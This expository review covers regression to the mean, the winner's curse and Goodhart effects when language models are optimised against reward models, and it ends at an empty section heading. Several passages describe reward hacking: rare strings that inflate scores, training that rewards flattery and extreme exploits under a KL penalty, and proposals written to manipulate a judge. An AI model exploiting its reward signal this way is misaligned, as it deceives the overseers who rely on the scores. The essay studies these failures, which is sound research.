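# Regression to the Mean and Selection Effects in Reward-Model-Based Optimisation

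## Reward models, selection and re-rating

For most prompts, a large language model can generate many different outputs of very uneven quality. Developers need to tell the better ones from the worse ones at a scale no team of human readers could manage. They usually use a reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons between outputs and gives each output a numerical score intended to predict which outputs people would prefer. Developers then keep the high-scoring outputs, or train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. This training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

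A reward model's scores contain error, so an output can get a high score because it is good, because the model happens to overrate it, or both. Anyone who selects the highest-scoring outputs will therefore select some that are overrated, and a second rater who took no part in the selection will tend to rate the selected outputs lower than the reward model did. Statisticians have known this effect since the nineteenth century as regression to the mean.

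### From comparisons to scores

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives an early and clear account of the procedure. The team, at OpenAI, wanted a model that writes good short summaries of Reddit posts. Paid labellers read a post with two candidate summaries and picked the better one, and the team released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. They then took a language model that could already write summaries, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained the resulting model on the comparisons.

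A comparison records only which of two outputs won, so some rule has to connect wins to scores. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write in this form:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a predicted win rate of 50%, and a difference of 1.0 gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

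Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding five points to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries in their data. A score of 2.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing gains on two reward models requires first putting them on a common scale.

The comparisons used to train reward models are noisy. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers carefully, and the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a test set of comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in taste and some from inattention, but either way, a reward model trained on a limited number of these judgements will fit some of the noise in them.

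### Three ways to optimise a score

The simplest method is best-of-n. The language model draws n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged but shifts the outputs that reach the user towards higher scores. Researchers measure the size of the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each optimised output, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original probability, then average over those outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

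For best-of-n the divergence has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

If all of a model's possible outputs are ranked by score, each has a position u between 0 for the worst and 1 for the best, and an ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. Taking the best of n draws makes an output at position u n × u^(n−1) times as likely, because any of the n draws could produce it and the other n − 1 must all land below it. The average logarithm of this ratio among the winners is the KL divergence of best-of-n from ordinary sampling. It equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Each doubling of n therefore adds less than 0.7 nats. The divergence is 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 1.84 for best-of-16, and 5.9 for best-of-1,000.

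The derivation assumes that no two draws ever tie. This is nearly true for long answers but false for a prompt to which the model always gives the same one-word reply. In that case, best-of-n leaves the output distribution unchanged, however large n is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) therefore treats the formula as an upper bound on the divergence.

Best-of-n requires generating n outputs each time a user wants one. Fine-tuning on selected outputs moves this extra computation into training. The developer draws many outputs for a large set of prompts, keeps the top-scoring ones, and trains the language model to imitate them by ordinary next-word prediction. A single output from the trained model then resembles, more or less closely, one that best-of-n would have selected from the original model. The developer can repeat the process with the new model.

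Reinforcement learning has no separate step of selection. The language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the higher-scoring outputs a little more probable, over and over. Left alone, this process can carry the model a long way from where it began. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, so that the model maximises

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

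where β sets how much a nat of movement costs. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps them similar to the ones that the reward model saw in its own training. The method can produce real improvement: in their experiment people preferred the summaries of a reinforcement-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

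### Regression to the mean and the winner's curse

In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Francis Galton compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, then averaged the heights of each pair of parents. Tall parents tended to have tall children and short parents short ones, but on average the children were only about two-thirds as far from the population mean as their parents. In the data from Galton's study reported in *Statistic Notes*, a medical journal's statistics column, parents with an average height between 70 and 71 inches had children who averaged 69.5 inches, in a population with a mean of 68.2.

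Galton attributed this regression to heredity. He thought that a child inherits partly from remote ancestors, who are average on the whole, and he compared their influence to water poured into wine. But his own table showed that tall children also have parents who are, on average, less tall than the children, which dilution by ancestors cannot explain. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, concludes that the effect is statistical, not genetic. It occurs wherever two measurements are imperfectly correlated and someone selects on one of them.

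Senn's own illustration is closer to the case of reward models. He simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 people on two occasions with no treatment in between. The average was close to 90 both times, and the correlation between the two readings was just under 0.8. On the first occasion, 285 people had a reading high enough to count as hypertensive. If a clinic called back only those 285, it would find that their average had fallen by more than 2 points, even though nobody had got better. Their first readings were high partly by chance, and that chance variation did not carry over to the second occasion. Most of the difference the clinic had selected for was real, so the group's average stayed well above the population's.

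The winner's curse is the same effect applied to someone who has to choose one option. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that when a decision-maker estimates the value of several alternatives and takes the one with the highest estimate, it will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Choosing creates the bias, because an alternative is more likely to have the highest estimate when its error is positive. With three alternatives of equal value, and errors with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high.

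Best-of-n makes this choice at every prompt. For unselected outputs, the errors in the scores would average out over thousands of prompts. Selected outputs tend to have scores that are too high at each prompt, so their average score is also too high, and adding prompts only makes the estimate of that inflated average more precise.

A second blood pressure reading from the same patient has a new random error, whereas a reward model that scores the same output twice gives the same number. The model's errors still act as noise in the sense that they vary between outputs in ways unrelated to quality, but only a rater with different errors can reveal them. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons will share some of the first one's errors, so it will fail to correct some inflated scores.

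### Why a second rating can be lower

Chance error is the simplest of several reasons why a selected output can lose points when someone else rates it. For example, a reward model might score one answer 0.4 too high because its wording happens to resemble a few winning examples in the training data, and score an equally good answer 0.3 too low. Such errors have no pattern that anyone could exploit on purpose, but selection still favours answers with positive errors, and an independent rater does not repeat those errors.

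Systematic error is tied to a recognisable property of the output. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens (fragments of text) that raise the score when simply repeated. Optimisation pushes outputs towards such properties. If the reward model overrates length, best-of-n will pick the longer outputs for most prompts, and reinforcement learning will teach the language model to write at length on every prompt. The error can also come from the preference data. Lambert notes that data which give too much weight to being supportive can reinforce a habit of agreeing with the user. A second reward model trained on similar data would then overrate flattery too, so the re-rated score would stay high even though quality had fallen.

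A change in the kind of output is a separate problem. A reward model may be quite accurate on ordinary outputs but a poor guide to outputs unlike any in its training comparisons. Answer length can also illustrate this. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, longer answers may really be better throughout the training data but stop being better at lengths the data never reached.

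Only the part of the fall in score that is due to chance error is regression to the mean in the strict sense. Its size depends on the score's reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. An analyst can estimate reliability from ordinary outputs before optimisation begins. If the language model has since learned a new habit or begun to produce outputs unlike those ordinary ones, its score can fall by more than that estimate predicts.

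These distinctions correspond fairly well to an existing classification of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its object once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four variants. Regressional Goodhart is chance error. The measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. Extremal Goodhart is the change in kind, where selection pushes into a region in which the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. The paper's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the measure, or on something linked to it, and so breaks the link with the goal. For example, when a teacher drills pupils in test-taking, their marks become a worse guide to what they know.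 Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that exploits the measure for its own goals.

Systematic error can fit more than one variant in this scheme. If a reward model overrates length and a developer only selects from outputs the language model would have written anyway, length behaves much like extra noise, and Manheim and Garrabrant would count the result as a worse case of the regressional variant. Once training makes the outputs longer, the developer is intervening on length, and the causal variant fits better. The same flaw in a reward model can therefore do modest damage under best-of-n and much more under reinforcement learning.

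Manheim and Garrabrant write that no choice of measure can avoid the regressional variant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can allow for it, and likens the step from regressional to extremal to the step from interpolation to extrapolation. These claims are compatible. Any imperfect score will overstate the quality of the outputs it selects, but someone who knows how noisy the score is can lower it by the right amount. This corrects the estimate of the chosen output's quality but does not improve the output itself.

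### What a re-rating measures

The proxy reward model is the one the developer optimises against, and the proxy gain is the rise in the average score it gives from before optimisation to after. The re-rated gain is the rise in the average score from a rater that was not used in the selection or training. That rater may be a group of people, a held-out reward model trained on separate data, or, in simulated experiments, a large "gold" reward model that stands in for people. The shortfall is the proxy gain minus the re-rated gain, with both on a common scale.

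Suppose the proxy score rises by 1.0 but the re-rated score by only 0.6. The outputs did improve, but by 0.4 less than the proxy score indicated. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gain of 1.0 means a new output should win 73% of comparisons with an old one, while a gain of 0.6 means it should win about 65%.

People often confuse whether selected outputs score lower when someone else rates them with how much of the reported gain survives. Statistical theory gives a strong reason to expect lower scores wherever the original score contains error that the second rater does not share. But a drop alone is weak evidence about whether the optimisation was worth doing. That depends on the share of the gain that survives, which can range from nearly all of it to below zero, if the optimised outputs are worse than the ones the developer started with. Overoptimisation, the stage at which the proxy score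 still rises while true quality falls, begins well before the outputs become worse than the originals. When quality first starts to fall, most of the improvement may remain, and the proxy score does not show the decline.

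## How far theory expects noisy scores to fall

A developer who knows how noisy a reward model is can work out in advance what share of a reported gain is real, provided the noise is simple enough. In the simplest case, each score has two parts:

score = quality + error

Quality is the average rating that a very large panel of suitable people would give the output, on the reward model's scale. Across a language model's outputs for one prompt, quality is normally distributed. The error is also normally distributed, with a mean of zero, and is independent of quality, so the reward model is as likely to overrate a poor output as a good one.

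### Expected quality at a given score

The variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the scores is the variance of quality plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share that comes from quality:

reliability = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When an output scores well above the mean, a natural estimate of its quality is the mean plus reliability times the score's distance from the mean. This attributes the distance to quality and error in proportion to their variances. Actual quality can differ from the estimate, but the estimate is right on average if these differences average zero at every score.

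To check this, compare how quality and the guess each vary with the score. The covariance of quality with the score is just the variance of quality, because the error is unrelated to quality and contributes nothing. The covariance of the guess with the score is reliability times the variance of the scores, which by the definition above is also the variance of quality. The remainder is the difference between quality and the guess, so its covariance with the score is zero. When quantities are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence. The remainder therefore averages zero among high scores as well as low ones, and

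expected quality = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

Gao and colleagues prove this result in an appendix. They also show that the same formula holds approximately when the errors are not normal, as long as they are small and bounded and quality is normal.

If quality and error each have a variance of 1, reliability is 0.5. An output that scores 3 points above average then has an expected quality 1.5 points above average. The quality of individual outputs with that score varies around this figure with a standard deviation of 0.71, and about one in sixty is worse than average.

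Nobody observes quality directly, but two raters are enough to estimate reliability if their errors are independent and equally large, because the correlation between their scores then equals the reliability. In Senn's blood pressure simulation, the two readings had a correlation of just under 0.8, so that was the reliability of a single reading. Someone who knew this figure could have predicted how far the hypertensive group's average would fall on the second reading.

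For best-of-n, the relevant variances are those among outputs for the same prompt. A reward model's scores might correlate well with human ratings across a mixed pool of prompts because they track which prompts the language model handles well, but this doesn't help in choosing between 16 answers to one question. Errors that affect all the answers to a prompt equally don't change which one is chosen. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, make this distinction in modelling systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best test score. They separate the error that all candidate rewrites share from the error specific to each, and only the specific error affects which candidate wins.

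### Best-of-n with equal parts quality and error

The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. Multiplying by the standard deviation of the scores gives the proxy gain:

proxy gain = expected maximum × standard deviation of the scores

real gain = reliability × proxy gain

The second line follows because the n outputs are independent draws, so once the winner's score is known, the other scores add no information about its quality. The winner's expected quality is therefore the same as that of any other output with that score.

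If quality and error each have a variance of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the gains are as follows.

| n | Expected maximum | Proxy gain | Real gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

Half the proxy gain is illusory at every n. Between n = 4 and n = 64, the real gain and the shortfall both more than double in points, so the larger shortfall doesn't mean that heavier selection has begun to do damage. Under this model, a developer who wants better outputs should always prefer a larger n if the extra samples required no additional resources.

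Gao and colleagues point out that if independent normal error were the only problem, true quality could never fall while the proxy score was rising. In their overoptimisation experiments it did fall, so they conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or some other kind of error was present.

The gains slow as n grows. Going from 16 outputs to 64 takes four times the computation but adds only 0.41 to the real gain. For large n, the expected maximum approaches √(2 log n) and the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n, so both the proxy gain and the real gain grow roughly with the square root of the divergence. Hu and Tang warn that the √(2 log n) approximation is poor at small n. For n = 4, it gives 1.67, while the true value is 1.03.

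Noise lowers the quality of the chosen output less than it distorts the reported gain. A perfect reward model would always pick the best of the 16 outputs and gain 1.77. The noisy one gains 1.25, or 71% of that, while its reported gain is 2.50. In general, the real gain is the gain from perfect selection times the square root of the reliability. A reward model with a reliability of only 0.25 would still achieve half of the possible gain, though its reported gain would be four times the real one.

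Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, point out that the winner's curse is worst when many candidates are close together. Prompts differ a great deal in how close their candidates are. Suppose the error variance is 1 on every prompt, but all outputs are equally good on half the prompts, while quality has a variance of 3 on the other half. The reported gain from best-of-16 is then 1.77 on the uniform prompts, all of it luck, and 3.53 on the varied ones, three-quarters of it real. Averaged over all the prompts, half the reported gain is real. An analyst who pooled the within-prompt variances before calculating reliability would get 0.6 and expect 60% of the gain to be real. When the error variance is the same on every prompt, pooling this way makes the forecast too optimistic.

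### Re-rating by someone with independent errors

Suppose a new rater scores the best-of-16 winners. This rater is as noisy as the reward model, with an error variance of 1, but its errors are independent of the reward model's. The new rater's errors didn't affect which outputs were chosen, so they still average zero among the winners. The new ratings therefore rise by 1.25 on average, which is the real gain.

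A rater with four times the error variance would show the same rise on average, but would need more outputs to measure it as precisely. With an error variance of 1, the new ratings of the winners have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so their mean over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.04. With an error variance of 4, the standard error is 0.07. Both are small compared with a shortfall of 1.25, so a developer can measure it with a rater that is less reliable than the reward model, as long as the two do not share errors.

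Shrinking the new ratings towards the mean as well would be a mistake, because shrinking compensates for selection and nobody has selected on the new ratings. If the developer then kept only the winners that the new rater liked best, those ratings would be inflated too, and an unbiased figure would require another rater.

Hu and Tang found the same pattern in their self-improvement experiments, where the noise came from scoring instructions on a small set of test items. Comparing the starting and current instructions on 64 items not used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points.

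### The breeder's equation and Tweedie's formula

Animal breeders have long used the same arithmetic. A breeder who keeps only the heaviest animals as parents can measure how far their average weight exceeds the herd's. This is the selection differential, S. The breeder's equation predicts how far the offspring's average will exceed the old herd average, a quantity called the response, R:

R = h² × S

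Here h², the heritability, is the share of the variance in weight that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. It corresponds to reliability, S to the proxy gain, and R to the real gain. Galton found that children were about two-thirds as far from the mean height as their parents, which gives an estimate of h² for height if we ignore everything else that families share.

The equation holds however the breeder selects, so it also applies when a developer keeps the top tenth of outputs for each prompt as training examples. If scores are normally distributed, the top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, almost the same as best-of-16. With a reliability of 0.5, half of that advantage is again real.

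Both formulas rely on quality being normally distributed. Tweedie's formula, which Efron applied to selection bias in 2011, drops this assumption and keeps only normal error. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, which covers methods for genetic studies, gives it in a form for errors with a variance of 1:

expected true value = z + d/dz log p(z)

where z is the observed score and p(z) is the density of all the observed scores. In the upper tail, high scores become rarer as z increases, so the slope of log p is negative and the formula lowers the score. If the scores are normal with mean zero and variance 2, as in the example above, the slope is −z/2 and the expected true value is z/2. This is the reliability formula again.

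If most outputs are similar and a few are much better, the density falls more gently in the upper tail, and the top scores need less correction. An analyst can estimate p(z) from the scores alone, without knowing how quality is distributed. However, the analyst still needs to know the error variance and estimate the density far out in the tail, where selection operates and there are few scores.

### Scores that do not fall on average

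Some imperfect scores do not fall on average after selection. Suppose the developer in the worked example replaces every score with its expected quality, which halves its distance from the mean. The order of the outputs stays the same, so best-of-16 picks the same winner. The winner's score is now 1.25 above the mean instead of 2.50, which equals its expected quality. This removes the average shortfall, although the new scores contain no more information about the outputs than the old ones did.

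A raw noisy score equals quality plus an error that is independent of quality, so high scores contain positive errors on average. With a shrunken score, quality equals the score plus an error that is independent of the score, so selecting high scores no longer favours positive errors. Raw scores also vary more than quality, while shrunken scores vary less, as any imperfect calibrated prediction does. In the example, the variance is 2 for raw scores, 1 for quality and 0.5 for shrunken scores.

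Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian shrinkage as the cure for the optimizer's curse. The decision-maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values of the alternatives before seeing any estimates, then combines it with each estimate by Bayes' rule and ranks the alternatives by their posterior means. Estimates above the prior mean come down, and noisier ones come down further. This can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. With a prior mean of zero, an estimate of 3 with a reliability of 0.4 shrinks to 1.2, while an estimate of 2 with a reliability of 0.8 shrinks to 1.6 and now ranks higher.

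The prior can also affect whether to accept the winner at all. In Hu and Tang's model, where the alternative is to keep the current instruction, the best rule with independent errors is to accept a change only if its measured gain exceeds

−(average true effect of proposed changes) × (variance of error / variance of true effects)

If proposed changes do 2 points of harm on average, and the error variance is four times the variance of the true effects, a change needs a measured gain of more than 8 points before it is more likely to help than to harm.

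Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a general version of the no-shortfall result on the way to a scaling law for reward gains. In their model, each possible output has an unknown true reward, and the developer has a dataset of comparisons between outputs. They set each output's proxy score to its expected true reward given that dataset. Next comes any rule for choosing an output, as long as it relies only on the dataset, the list of outputs that suit the prompt, and chance. Given the dataset, the rule picks each output with some probability. The average true reward from picking an output is its expected true reward given the data, which is its proxy score. Weighting by the probabilities and averaging over possible datasets gives

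expected true reward of the chosen output = expected proxy score of the chosen output

The argument requires the proxy score to be the correct expectation, which requires the correct prior. It also requires the list of available outputs to be unrelated to their true rewards and to the comparison data. It does not require a normal distribution, and it holds however hard the rule optimises.

Getting the prior right is the hard part in practice. If the developer in the worked example believed that quality had a variance of 3 when it was really 1, they would calculate a reliability of 0.75 and shrink the best-of-16 gain to 1.87, a third of which would still be unreal. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more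 so after selection.

### How close reward models come to calibration

Developers rarely shrink reward scores explicitly. But maximum likelihood, the usual method for fitting a reward model to comparisons, already does much of the shrinking if there is enough data.

The reason is the training penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the winning output. Suppose labellers prefer one kind of answer to another in 70% of comparisons. A model that predicts 70% gets an average penalty of 0.61, while one that predicts 90% gets 0.76. Training therefore pulls the predicted win rate towards the actual one. If nothing in the text helps the model tell two outputs apart, its best prediction is 50%, which means giving them equal scores. With plenty of comparisons and a flexible enough model, disagreements and slips among the labellers average out, and the scores spread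 only as far as the evidence in the text justifies.

This is calibration of win rates, which is close to calibration of quality but not identical. Suppose output A is equally likely to match output B in quality or exceed it by 4, and the reward model cannot distinguish the two cases. The average gap is 2, but A wins 50% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second, or 74% overall. A calibrated reward model would therefore score A only about 1.05 higher than B. In such cases it would predict the win rate correctly but understate the average gap in quality.

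Calibration on ordinary outputs largely carries over to best-of-n winners, because each winner is an ordinary output that the developer picked by its score. If, for each prompt, ordinary outputs with a given score are on average as good as that score implies, the winners will be too. The training data normally compares two outputs for the same prompt, so training penalises errors in their relative scores, which are the kind that matter for best-of-n.

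The argument fails when there is little data. Suppose one output has beaten another in a single comparison, and the model is free to give each output any score. Maximum likelihood pushes the two scores infinitely far apart, because that gives the observed result a probability of 100%. A Bayesian with a sensible prior would move them apart only slightly. Real reward models generalise across outputs, and developers usually stop training long before scores become extreme, but the scores are still biased towards being too far apart. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance, and that above this number more data raised the true quality of the optimised outputs and reduced overoptimisation.

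Their experiment also shows that correctly scaling proxy scores on ordinary outputs is not enough to keep them accurate under optimisation. Their simulated labeller always preferred the output with the higher gold score, however small the difference, which left the proxy reward models' scores miscalibrated. They corrected this by rescaling each proxy's scores to fit validation labels that reflected the gold model's degree of confidence. The proxy scores still rose well beyond the gold scores under optimisation.

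A calibration check on ordinary outputs includes few with very high scores. Best-of-1,000 mostly picks from the top few tenths of a percent of outputs, and a check on 10,000 ordinary outputs would include only about ten from the top tenth of a percent. An error confined to that region would barely affect the average penalty in training, so training does little to correct it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) similarly notes that the outputs selected by best-of-n become less typical as n increases.

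Reinforcement learning goes further, because it can produce outputs that the original language model would almost never have written. A true Bayesian expectation would still be safe, because it would return to the prior mean for any output about which the comparisons are uninformative, giving the optimiser no reason to favour that output. A maximum-likelihood reward model instead extrapolates from whatever patterns fitted its training data, and can give an unfamiliar output a very high score. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof from 2023 that training a language model against a plain maximum-likelihood reward can fail even in a simple setting where the reward estimate converges on the truth. Training against a version that lowers scores where the data are sparse succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant outputs.

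*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme example with no measurement noise. Treatment strength ranges from 0 to 1, and the benefit rises to a peak somewhere below 1, then falls to zero at full strength. A model fitted to data from randomly assigned treatments is accurate and calibrated over those data, but it misses the decline and recommends full strength. If the true peak is at 0.9, the model predicts that full strength will give the patient 95% of the best achievable benefit, when it actually gives none. The reliability formula would not have lowered this prediction, because reliability is 1 when there is no noise.

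## Why scores can fall further than noise alone predicts

The reliability formula assumes that errors are normally distributed, independent of quality and equally variable for every output. Gao and colleagues observed declines in quality, so at least one of these assumptions fails in practice. Quality can decline when a few errors are very large, when errors vary more for poor outputs than for good ones, or when optimisation reaches outputs that the reward model's training data barely covered.

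### Light and heavy tails

A distribution has a light tail if extreme values become rare at least as fast as some exponential curve falls, and a heavy tail if they become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. The normal distribution has a light tail. Fewer than 1% of the values more than 4 standard deviations above its mean are also more than 5 standard deviations above it. If the chance of exceeding x instead falls as 1/x³, the tail is heavy, and about half of the values above 4 are also above 5.

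*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), explains how heavy tails change what a high score means. Suppose an output's quality and error add up to 6. If both have standard normal distributions, a quality of 3 and an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a quality of 0 and an error of 6. If both have densities proportional to e^(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed, the uneven split is nearly three times as likely as the even one. With heavy tails like these, very high scores come from extreme quality or extreme error, and rarely from some of each. If the error has the heavier tail, nearly all very high scores come from error.

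A rare glitch has a similar effect. In the earlier worked example, quality and error each have a variance of 1. Suppose that one output in 1,000, regardless of quality, also contains a string that makes the reward model give it a score of 20.

| n | Proxy gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.8 | 1.23 |
| 64 | 4.3 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 14.3 | 0.84 |
| 4,000 | 19.7 | 0.05 |

At n = 64, a glitch seldom turns up. At n = 1,000, at least one output contains the string 63% of the time, and in those cases an output of only average quality wins. A straight-line correction fitted to ordinary outputs would put the real gain at 42% of the proxy gain, or about 6 points at n = 1,000, but the real gain is 0.84. An analyst who checked 500 ordinary outputs would have a 60% chance of seeing no glitch.

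*Whether or Where?* (2026) argues that the shape of a reward model's miscalibration among top scores determines whether best-of-n performance can decline as n grows, and its location determines the n at which the decline begins. On the PPE benchmark, a test set for reward models, such miscalibration occurred mainly in code generation.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty on KL divergence, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty need not keep the language model away from extreme errors. If the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some version of the model reaches the target within the limit.

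Their proof constructs one. Pick a high threshold t, raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, and scale down all the others to make room. The favoured outputs each score more than t, so together they add roughly c or more to the mean score. For large t, the KL cost is at most about

(c/t) × −log P(score > t)

With a light tail such as e^−t, the negative log probability is t, so the KL divergence stays at c however high the threshold. With a heavy tail, the negative log probability grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. Suppose that P(score > t) is 1/t³, c is 10 and t is 10,000. The altered model then produces an output scoring above 10,000 once in every 1,000 attempts, which raises the mean score by more than 10 points. The KL divergence is about 0.02 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4.

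Nearly all of this model's outputs are the same as before, so their average quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues show that if quality is light-tailed, average quality can rise no higher than the starting model's level as the divergence goes to zero. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this combination of unlimited reward and no gain in quality.

They also prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales. Since the score is quality plus error, this factor is the product of e^(quality/β) and e^(error/β). Because quality and error are independent, the error factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality. In the worked example, β = 0.5 raises quality and error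 by 2 points each, and β = 0.25 raises them by 4 each, so half the gain in score is a gain in quality, as under best-of-n.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty will more likely increase both reward and divergence, which leaves room for quality to improve. They are more worried about training that holds divergence near a target. A model trained this way can gain reward by making rare exploits more extreme, but it must offset the extra divergence by exploiting less often or giving up quality elsewhere. Once the exploits supply most of the reward, giving up quality loses less reward. A bounded reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but it can introduce a different error when true values are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have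 no incentive to seek the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as before, so it cannot concentrate probability on a few extreme outputs in the same way. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the proxy score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. Quality can still fall, however, as in the glitch example.

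### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens were close to normally distributed, as were Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might have come from a heavy tail.

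Sampling gives little information about events rarer than one in 30,000, so they also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was only about 2.6 points above the Llama model's average, and the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model, the same as best-of-n with n around 1.7 million, and would raise the mean score by less than 0.03.

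This is decent evidence that these two models had no enormous errors that an optimiser could easily find. It doesn't rule out rarer exploits, since the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible sequences, and it is weak evidence about newer or larger reward models. The tests also measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce light-tailed scores only if a heavy tail in true quality cancelled them out.

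### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light tails, and light-tailed independent errors do no lasting harm, then something else must explain the declines that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent.

Their counterexample shows how little dependence this takes. Quality has a standard normal distribution. Outputs within one standard deviation of average get a normal error with a variance of 4, and all other outputs get no error. The scores are unbiased at every level of quality, and the errors are light-tailed. But a score of 5 almost always belongs to a mediocre output with a large error, because outputs of that quality are so rare. Expected quality is 0.74 among outputs that score above 1, but only 0.34 among those that score above 3. As the threshold rises further, expected quality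 approaches 1, not zero as the paper states, because the best of the mediocre outputs need the smallest errors to reach a high score. The paper's conclusion still holds, since expected quality stays bounded however high the score goes. If the very good outputs had the same error variance as the mediocre ones, expected quality would grow without limit, so removing their error makes the optimised result worse.

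A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* on the Alignment Forum objected more broadly that a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in different domains. The reviewer saw no reason why such failures should resemble independent noise. A strong optimiser searches for cases where the proxy fails. For example, smiling faces are normally a sign of happy people, but not in a world filled with lifeless imitations of people. Similarly, an expert can normally judge a research proposal well, but perhaps not one written to manipulate its reader.

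The post calls independence a strong assumption that real life violates. Ambitious plans, for instance, probably vary more in value and are also harder to judge. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a follow-up from 2024, describes independence as the weakest part of the earlier work and drops it for the result about KL penalties. The objection mainly affects the reassuring theorems, because without independence light tails no longer guarantee that quality will improve. Heavy-tailed scores still allow huge rewards with a tiny KL divergence, whether or not error is related to quality. The shape of the tail alone therefore can't determine whether quality improves. One commenter on the follow-up concluded that without independence the theory predicts almost nothing, but that goes too far, since specific kinds of dependence lead to specific predictions.

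Dependence can also make optimisation harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that when the goal is light-tailed and the discrepancy between measure and goal is heavy-tailed, the weak law holds if the two are independent, but the strong law can hold if they are not.

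### False gains in sparsely covered regions

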